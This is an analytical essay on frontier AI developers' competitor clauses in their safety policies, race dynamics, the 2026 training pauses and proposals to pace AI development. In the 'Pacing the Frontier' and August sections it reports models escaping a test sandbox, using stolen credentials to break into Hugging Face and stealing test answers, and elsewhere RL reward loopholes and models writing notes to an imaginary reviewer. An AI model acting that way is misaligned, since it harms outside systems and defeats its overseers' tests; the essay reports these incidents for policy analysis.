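On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its whole policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under version 2, a model that dramatically sped up AI research would have required security good enough to stop a state from stealing it. In version 3 that level of security is only one of the recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

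Williams and Freund describe the change to Anthropic's policy as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't have similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. The two policies would lead to similar results if everyone knew exactly what every developer was doing. But developers know little about each other's unreleased models, and when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, the new policy doesn't require the strong safeguards that the old one kept in place.

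### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer builds or releases a system with dangerous abilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done so and judge that relaxing the requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

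In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind presented some safeguards as recommendations for the industry, because they do little good unless every relevant developer adopts them. It said its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. This position is close to the one Anthropic took a year later, but it drew far less criticism, perhaps because fewer people had believed that Google would pause.

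Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 includes a comparison with rivals in its danger threshold. The highest risk level covers a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a rival has already released a model that enables the same attack, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables it, so the threshold can move without Meta deciding to loosen it. This suited Meta, which was then giving away models somewhat behind the best.

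| Policy | Trigger | Evidence needed | Who decides | What changes | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 | A reckless bad actor threatens imminent global catastrophe | No standard given | Anthropic, after consulting governments | Restrictions may loosen | The case for loosening, as far as possible |
| Anthropic, version 2 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | No standard given | The board, on a proposal from management | Required safeguards may fall | The overall risk from AI, including Anthropic's |
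| Anthropic, version 3: in the lead | No rival will soon have a "highly capable" model | "Clear evidence" | Management | Anthropic delays until it can argue that the risk is contained | No duty to announce that the clause applies |
| Anthropic, version 3: careful rivals | Every rival with such a model, or close to one, can argue that the risk is contained | "Strong evidence" | Management | Anthropic matches them, delaying if necessary | Same |
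| Anthropic, version 3: better safeguard | A rival has a much better safeguard at a similar cost | "Strong evidence" | Management | Anthropic makes a significant effort to match it | Same |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival has a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation | Management, with board oversight | Safeguards may fall, but not to the rival's level | The change, and support for the claim to be safer than the rival |
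| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar measures | None given | Not specified | Google may not adopt some measures | Nothing specified |

### What Anthropic promises to do if it leads

The three rows for version 3 come from Appendix A of the policy. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, lists version 3.4, from July, as the newest. The change log records no revision of the three commitments since February, but Anthropic has twice reworked the definition that the first two depend on.

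A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. In February, that meant being able to compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold is crossed if either Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five, or AI progress runs, or Anthropic expects it to run, at double speed.

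If a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by 9, counting both more chips and better methods, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and with the fastest pace it has sustained under those conditions over at least three generations of models. Automated research must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. Progress at a constant speed doesn't count, even if it would have been far slower without AI.

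This definition makes the first commitment hard to apply. An outsider can test what a rival's released model does, but the double-speed route concerns how fast research is going inside a company. To show that no competitor will soon reach double speed, Anthropic would need clear evidence of how fast OpenAI and Google are working, and even its own pace is hard to judge. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a review of Anthropic's August risk report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which had access to the unredacted text. METR calculated that the private figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, just short of double. It thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. In November Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold, based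 on what it expected from future models, so whether the first commitment applied then depended on how close its rivals were.

Anthropic has never defined "clear evidence", "soon" or "significant lead". Suppose it is nine months ahead and its closest rival keeps working at the usual speed while Anthropic waits. Anthropic can delay for seven months if a significant lead means at least two months, but only three if it means at least six. The policy allows either reading, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, makes the judgement calls about what it means.

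Anthropic needs clear evidence of its lead before it has to delay, but it can end the delay as soon as it "no longer believe[s]" that the lead is significant. A company that is 70 per cent sure it is well ahead may not have to delay at all, and one already delaying can stop because of a rumour. In the race models, a leader's most damaging mistake is to think that a rival is closer than it is, and this wording makes it easier to act on that mistake.

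The commitment for careful rivals is also hard to trigger because Anthropic needs strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, is careful. If there were four such competitors and Anthropic had an 80 per cent chance of getting that evidence for each, its chance of getting it for all four would be about 41 per cent, assuming the cases were independent. A single secretive or careless company therefore releases Anthropic from its duty to match the others. The commitment about better safeguards is easier to trigger because it takes only one rival, but Anthropic doesn't promise to delay anything under it.

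None of the three commitments requires a delay when rivals are close and at least one is careless, or when Anthropic can't tell whether that is the case. Anthropic must still keep its existing protections against biological and chemical misuse and publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If it relies on *marginal risk*, the argument that its models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose, it must also publish how it compares with competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

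Anthropic can also pause when the appendix does not require it. According to its revision notes, this was already true in February, and Anthropic clarified it in version 3.1 after readers asked. In the current text, Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, though the same people would make that decision.

### Does a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

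Anthropic gave more practical reasons in its announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (2026). It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would alarm governments and other companies, but it turned out to be hard to tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because better models had come out by the time it finished. The US government had become less interested in regulation, and some of the higher safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

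Whether pausing alone does harm depends on how a disaster would happen. Suppose a careless rival's model has a 20 per cent chance of causing one, and Anthropic's model has the same chance if the company rushes but a 5 per cent chance if it takes its time. If the two models fail independently, the total risk is 36 per cent when Anthropic rushes and 24 per cent when it waits. For rushing to be as safe as waiting, Anthropic's presence at the front would have to cut the rival's risk to 5 per cent, through its research or its influence on regulators, which is a lot to expect from a competitor.

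The argument works better for misuse, since criminals could use the rival's unprotected model instead. It also works better if only the first powerful AI matters, as in the 2013 race model. But the threshold in Appendix A concerns AI that speeds up its own development, and a second such system out of control could easily add to the danger from the first. Anthropic nonetheless treats all these cases as one collective action problem.

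### Did Anthropic break a commitment?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily think the company was "binding [itself] to the mast", and wishes the first version hadn't given that impression.

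Karnofsky's case against binding commitments is mostly practical. He thinks Anthropic's old policy worked well when it set a difficult but possible target, such as making it hard to trick Claude into helping with biological weapons. That work needed many busy teams to cooperate, and he doubts they would have managed it without the policy. The next level would have required protection against state hackers, and he saw no way to achieve this within about two years except by pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. A company that would have to pause or slow down that much has a reason to decide that its model hasn't quite crossed the threshold. Karnofsky expects Anthropic to describe the risks more honestly without that pressure.

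Karnofsky describes the competitor commitments as a signal of Anthropic's intentions, with little upside or downside, and says that solving the coordination problem would require a different mechanism. He rejected a rule that would make Anthropic pause unless it had evidence about its rivals' safeguards, because the company often can't get such evidence and might be forced into a costly pause that nobody thought useful. He also thinks that some companies not far behind would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. If he is right about them, the policy's appendix is unlikely to restrain any company except Anthropic, and Anthropic only when it is comfortably ahead.

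Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the footnote in version 2 had made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. They thought it better to admit this than to keep a promise until it became inconvenient and then argue that Anthropic's share of the risk was small. (Version 3 still lets Anthropic make that argument, though with more disclosure and sometimes the board's approval.) They also valued the new Risk Reports, which cover some models the company uses only internally. But they worried that other developers would copy the weaker commitments without the reports, and noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress. They added that if the problem really is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

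The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), where he accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on when deciding whether to support it. He cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and scolded him for not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum that hosts much of this debate, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to act otherwise. After the change, Hubinger replied that he had meant only that the policy was clear about where the lines were, and had not promised that they would never move.

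Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for dropping the old policy openly and in advance, and he doesn't think it should have kept the policy no matter what. His complaint is about trust. He sees the same pattern as in the dispute over pushing the frontier, with Anthropic benefiting from the stronger interpretation and later pointing to the weaker one. He now treats everything in the policy as a statement of intent. He also expects "you should see one of the other guys" to become an excuse for releasing almost anything. He promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. That makes a report by Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, somewhat relevant, since it says the company stopped the general release of new advanced models in November.

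Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic did more than use the old exception. Under version 2, Anthropic could lower its safeguards once a rival was crossing a threshold without equivalent protection. It never said that any rival had done so, and it states in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had not arisen. It removed the commitment because it expected to need the exception later. Karnofsky is also right that the policy was always open to revision. But a company that may rewrite a commitment before it becomes hard to keep hasn't committed to much, and Anthropic's staff would have served their critics better by saying so in 2023.

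### Two developers that each fear the other

Competitor clauses are supposed to stop a careful developer from losing to a careless one, but each developer applies them based on its own beliefs. Suppose developers A and B are level and equally careful. Each is close to a highly capable model and would like to spend another six months on safety. Each wrongly believes that the other is two months ahead and less careful. As in the earlier example, a model has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster if its developer does the safety work and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't, and the two models fail independently.

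The table shows what could happen if both companies adopted the same clause and used whatever freedom it gave them.

| Clause that both adopt | How each developer would apply it | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 | The rival is an ordinary competitor, so there is no emergency. Both do the safety work. | About 10% |
| Anthropic, version 2 | The rival seems about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Both may skip the work. | 36% |
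| Anthropic, version 3 | Neither thinks it leads, and neither thinks its rival is careful. Neither has to delay. | 36% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Neither can confirm that the rival has a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, because it doesn't. Both do the work. | About 10% |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | The rival doesn't seem to be adopting similar measures. Both may skip the work. | 36% |

Version 2 has one advantage over version 3 in this case, because it would require each company to acknowledge the danger publicly and lobby for regulation, and the other might then learn that it had been misjudged. By then, though, both would have lowered their safeguards, so each company's belief that the other was careless would have become correct.

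Under version 3, the companies would have to publish their comparison with each other only if they used it to justify going ahead. Risk Reports appear every three to six months and can be up to 30 days out of date when published, so a company that thinks it is two months behind is unlikely to wait for its rival's next report.

OpenAI's clause is the best of the recent ones because it requires a company to rigorously confirm its belief about a rival before loosening its safeguards, and a false belief is hard to confirm. It also requires the company's safeguards to remain more protective than the rival's. Two companies can't both meet that requirement, so if both loosened their safeguards, at least one would have to tighten them again once they compared evidence. However, OpenAI decides for itself what counts as rigorous confirmation, and a frightened company may lower its standards.

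Whether better information would help A and B depends on what they learn. Learning only that they are level could make them race harder, as it does in the 2013 model. If each had strong evidence that the other was careful, version 3's second commitment would take effect, and both would have to match each other's precautions, delaying if necessary. An outside inspector could provide that evidence.

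Anthropic could also shift the burden of proof by promising to delay a highly capable model unless it had clear evidence that a careless rival was close behind or ahead. A and B would both wait under this rule, since neither could find such evidence. Karnofsky's objection to costly pauses would still apply, because Anthropic might sometimes wait unnecessarily and lose money and influence. But the present rule might sometimes lead it to race when it doesn't need to, and most of the people this would put at risk don't work for Anthropic.

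## Anthropic near the front: restricted release, pauses and pacing in 2026

In April 2026, two months after it rewrote its policy, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to put on general sale. The model was much better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic attributed the decision to its "large increase in capabilities". Anthropic gave access only to a limited set of partners, for use in cyber defence, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

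If the partners could find and fix flaws before anyone else had a similar model, attackers would have fewer left to exploit when they got one. Within weeks, Mythos Preview had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, according to Anthropic's June report *When AI builds itself*. Fixing them was slower. In a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). That is a repair rate of about 4 per cent, though maintainers may have fixed some flaws without the ledger showing it. The partners had only about five months before GLM-5.3 made roughly similar hacking abilities free to download.

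The restriction cost Anthropic sales, but the company kept using the model itself. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. A restricted release can therefore lengthen a lead, because the developer builds its next model with a tool that rivals can't use or copy through its outputs. Anthropic got no such benefit from keeping Claude private in 2022, so restricting Mythos is weaker evidence of a willingness to make sacrifices than the earlier decision was.

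The company's other actions that spring, described later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), are better evidence. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. For about a month, it also froze changes to the tasks it used for *reinforcement learning*, a training method in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. If a task has a loophole, the model can learn to cheat. In February, Anthropic had discarded three days of training because Mythos Preview was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. During the April freeze, it found problems with more than a tenth of the tasks. Anthropic doesn't say that it stopped training during the freeze, so this was a modest use of a lead, but it did put people and time into safety that could have gone into products.

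### The June report on pausing alone

In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that AI was taking over much of the work of building AI. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its software. In a more telling test, each model had to speed up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

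Claude was less good at deciding what to try. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive path, and had its models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time.

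Favaro and Clark thought slowing down would probably be good if it could be done effectively. They expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it, and who decides. Checking would be difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. A company that secretly continued could end up in the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations called this an extremely complex form of arms control. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai stressed the strict limits Anthropic had placed on its proposal.

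They wrote that a company could pause alone immediately, but that this would accomplish much less, because "it would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation the world needs.

That is true only if the pause is longer than the company's lead. Even then, if the company that takes over the lead is about as careful, the pause does little harm and gives the first company time to work on its own model. Favaro and Clark worried about the least cautious developers catching up, but they didn't argue that Anthropic's closest competitor was one of them.

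The remark about the front-runner also suggests that Anthropic thought it was in the lead, since a pause by a company in third place wouldn't change who leads. This is an inference from one sentence, but Anthropic has said little else in public about where it thinks it stands.

### The government restricts the leader

About a week later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two best models, both new, from foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. Fable 5 had safeguards against misuse and was for ordinary customers, while Mythos 5 ran without its cybersecurity safeguards and went to selected partners. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for everyone, according to Kahn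 (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

The government did not publish the order at the time, so the reasons for it come from news reports. According to RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, Amazon had told the administration about a way around the safeguards that gave access to Mythos 5, and the White House was worried about China using it. The Commerce Department withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because they thought the model had similar abilities.

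The race models leave out this disadvantage of being ahead. Whoever first builds a model that frightens the government will be the first to face restrictions, and may lose customers to a rival that the government hasn't yet noticed. In this case OpenAI faced restrictions soon enough that it probably gained little. But a leader that expects such treatment has a reason to play down what its models can do, which would make everyone's estimates of the lead less accurate.

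### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had escaped from a closed environment where they were being tested on hacking problems. They found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to break into the model-hosting site Hugging Face and steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face noticed and contained the break-in days before OpenAI connected it to its models.

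On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". An unofficial copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) showed 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous. The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies within hours.

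The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the American government to support an international effort to build those tools. They didn't ask anyone to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories. He said they were concerned about how the technology was advancing but didn't want a pause. They wanted the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party.

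The usual explanation for this caution was that no company could risk slowing down alone, a situation that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described as a prisoner's dilemma. Within three weeks, OpenAI announced that it had slowed down on its own.

### Two companies pause in August

On 7 August OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was pausing any work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI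 slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

OpenAI gave more details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After the Hugging Face break-in, it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also begun to monitor its models much more closely during training, and estimated that this took about 20 per cent as much computing as the work being monitored. At that rate, ten weeks of monitoring would use as much computing as two weeks of work, so the monitoring may end up slowing OpenAI more than the pause did.

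The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and judged its safeguards good enough for a release, with the most advanced hacking abilities limited at first to a small group of testers. OpenAI had built a test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, that gave models very hard problems and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving them. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of cases and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had trained Astra with that incident in mind, so the model could still fail in ways nobody has seen yet. Epoch AI was testing the model under the name GPT-6 Astra later in September, and OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

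Nothing in OpenAI's announcements suggests that it considered using its competitor clause to relax these safeguards.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic said its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might make a pause like OpenAI's necessary. That claim is a little awkward, because Anthropic's models had broken into real computer systems during tests, in three incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July and another that Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. On 31 August Anthropic also disclosed that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. Judging by the dates, that pause was probably under way when Anthropic spoke to Axios, though Anthropic may have thought of it as narrower than OpenAI's because it applied only to some tasks.

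The two pauses overlapped, but OpenAI could not have learned of Anthropic's from a public announcement before making its own. Anthropic had made the same mistake when it held back Claude in 2022.

A company near the front can therefore stop part of its training for a few weeks without losing its place, at least if a close rival is doing the same. The August pauses don't show what would happen if a pause lasted longer or the rival kept training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than case-by-case decisions (*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

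### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei proposed a way to get there in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that two things had changed his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of AI agents attacked outsiders to do well on a test. He feared that in six to twelve months, agents that behaved just as badly but were more capable could take over computers across the entire internet.

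He thought proposals to pause in 2023 had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study these problems directly. He thought an extra year or two before AI becomes critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk. He used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take long enough to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

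The plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of continuing access that employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
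2. *Coordination among democracies.* Leading companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can advance without checks.
3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first step, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other companies. The table separates what developers can do alone from what depends on their rivals.

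| Measure | Who has to act | Does it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted release of Mythos Preview | Anthropic | No |
| Short training pauses | Each company | No, but a long pause costs more if rivals continue |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic and the evaluators | No |
| Common standards and limits on speed | Companies in democracies, with government support | Yes |
| Global agreement | Governments, including China's | Yes |
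| Delay under Anthropic's lead clause | Anthropic | Yes, it applies only if no rival is close |

The first step doesn't slow anything down by itself, but an independent evaluator could give rivals reason to believe a promise to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh recommended this kind of checking on theoretical grounds. With an evaluator in place, OpenAI and Anthropic might also not have had to guess about each other in August. Still, Anthropic's only unconditional commitment is to let outsiders observe its work, and every part of the plan that would limit its speed depends on someone else acting.

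### Would pacing help China or protect the leaders?

The most common objection is that China won't slow down. If American companies worked at half speed for a year while Chinese companies kept their usual pace, the Americans would gain six months of extra time for safety and lose about six months of their lead. At that rate, gaining the extra year that Amodei hopes for would use up a year of lead, which is probably more than America has.

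Amodei writes that a coordinated strategy would give developers this time without sacrificing America's lead. That would require China to slow down too, through an agreement or because it had fewer chips and fewer outputs from American models to train on. Restricting chips and outputs could partly work, but nobody knows how much it would slow Chinese developers. Coordination among American companies alone could probably gain a few months, and a year looks possible only with the third step.

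The Toda Peace Institute made a related objection to an essay that Amodei had published in June. It argued that if AI is as dangerous as he thinks, a coalition of democracies can't govern it alone. It wanted the United Nations to start work on verification before the next big advance. It also wanted a body representing more than one coalition to have the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. These proposals would deal with the objection about China better than Amodei's second step does. But Favaro and Clark had pointed out that earlier arms control regimes took decades to build, and Amodei was worried about the next six to twelve months.

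Another objection is that pacing would protect the companies already in front. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that favour it. Whether they are right about this plan depends on whether it limits how fast companies improve or the level they can reach. If a leader scores 174 on some index of ability, a follower scores 160, and a rule lets each improve by 10 points a year, the follower will stay 14 points behind for as long as the rule lasts. If the rule instead bars anyone from going above 180 without passing certain safety tests, the follower can catch up while the leader waits. A ceiling is fairer to followers, and it is closer to the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leader waits for the follower to draw level. Amodei's phrase, "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", could describe either rule.

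In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. That would help a start-up, but not a company with enough money to compete with Anthropic for the lead.

Competition law is a more immediate problem. If rival companies agree to delay their products, customers may have to wait longer or pay more, and courts are usually suspicious of such agreements whatever the motive. To pace themselves, companies would also have to tell each other how capable their next models are and when they plan to release them, which is information a cartel would also want. Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they need government support.

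Six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers filed a lawsuit claiming that the companies' leaders had in effect reached an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the competition lawyers and other experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

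A law that made every leading developer meet the same safety tests would avoid much of the problem, because the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything among themselves. Embedded evaluators also raise less difficulty, because Anthropic can admit them without agreement from other companies, and they can report whether it is keeping its commitments without sharing its plans with OpenAI.

### Twice as fast

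While Amodei was calling for slower progress, METR was measuring how fast Anthropic was moving. It had about 11 weeks of the company's internal data, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. On 5 November, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and it thought help from AI was much of the reason (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

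The dates alone don't justify calling this hypocrisy, because Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast under pacing, and work that Anthropic did before September will have affected the models METR studied. But METR's finding shows that Anthropic wasn't yet holding itself to the old pace. It was speeding up and about to sell shares to the public when it called for restraint.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's publications, and METR had the right to say whether its conclusions depended on what was missing. In the main assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it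 could help other developers go faster. Removing it is a reasonable way to protect a lead and perhaps to slow a race. But outsiders then have to trust METR about how fast Anthropic is moving, even though Anthropic wants the world to coordinate on the pace of development.

Deciding what to measure is also difficult. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in abilities. He added that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 computing operations, and that outside estimates had usually been too high. He still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

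If Kaplan is right, limiting the size of training runs would be a poor way to pace AI. In Anthropic's policy, the example of a normal year is a ninefold gain, with computing and better methods each contributing a factor of three. A freeze on computing would leave the threefold gain from methods, which is half the usual progress on the logarithmic scale that researchers normally use. A pacing rule therefore has to be based on tests of what models can do. Kaplan's figures also make it harder for outsiders to judge a lead, because they can infer less about a rival's models from its chips and electricity bills than people had assumed.

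### Did Anthropic's lead clause apply?

Anthropic's promise to use a lead for safety came closest to taking effect in November. It applies only if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

The first condition was probably met on 10 November, when Anthropic told investors that it had reached its threshold for AI-accelerated research. A day earlier, however, Anthropic wrote in its technical description of Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about an existing model and the other is about where the company expects its research to go. But if Anthropic based its decision on future models, it presumably expected one to meet the threshold soon, although Anthropic itself decides how soon counts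 as "imminent".

Crossing the threshold can also require outside review, regardless of what rivals do. If a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, Anthropic must give the full text to at least one outside reviewer, who then publishes an assessment.

The second condition looks much weaker. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so this lead equalled about four months of progress. Anthropic's clear lead among released models ended eight days after the release, on 17 November, when Epoch AI reported that the new GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2. The testing firm Artificial Analysis still ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second.

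However, the clause isn't about released models, and both companies have better ones that the public can't use. In August Anthropic had an internal-only model that was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Risk Report*. At the end of that month, OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run to train future versions of Astra. The table uses invented figures to show how much this could matter. It assumes that the two companies' public models are level and that Anthropic's best private model is four months ahead of its public one.

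| OpenAI's best private model, compared with its public one | Anthropic's true position |
|---|---|
| 1 month ahead | 3 months ahead |
| 4 months ahead | Level |
| 7 months ahead | 3 months behind |

The case in the last row is plausible, since OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it. Anthropic knows how good its own private models are, but to have clear evidence of a lead it would also need to know about OpenAI's. It may have learned something from customers, new employees or evaluators who work with both companies. But in September, a few weeks after OpenAI reported rapid progress in its internal research, Amodei wrote publicly that AI's ability to build its successors was "starting to happen across the industry". It is hard to see how Anthropic could believe this and also have clear evidence that no competitor would soon reach the same threshold.

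Even a real lead of a few months might not have been enough for the clause to apply. If OpenAI was four months behind in November, it would reach the threshold in about March. Most people would call that soon, which would rule the clause out. But four months would have been plenty of time for a serious round of safety work.

Public evidence therefore suggests that the condition of a clear lead probably wasn't met, and that the clause probably didn't require Anthropic to delay anything. Anthropic doesn't appear to have said whether it considered the clause or what it concluded, and the policy doesn't oblige it to. Eadicicco's report that Anthropic stopped general releases of new advanced models in November doesn't show whether the clause required a delay, because the company can pause for other reasons and the clause would cover development as well as release.

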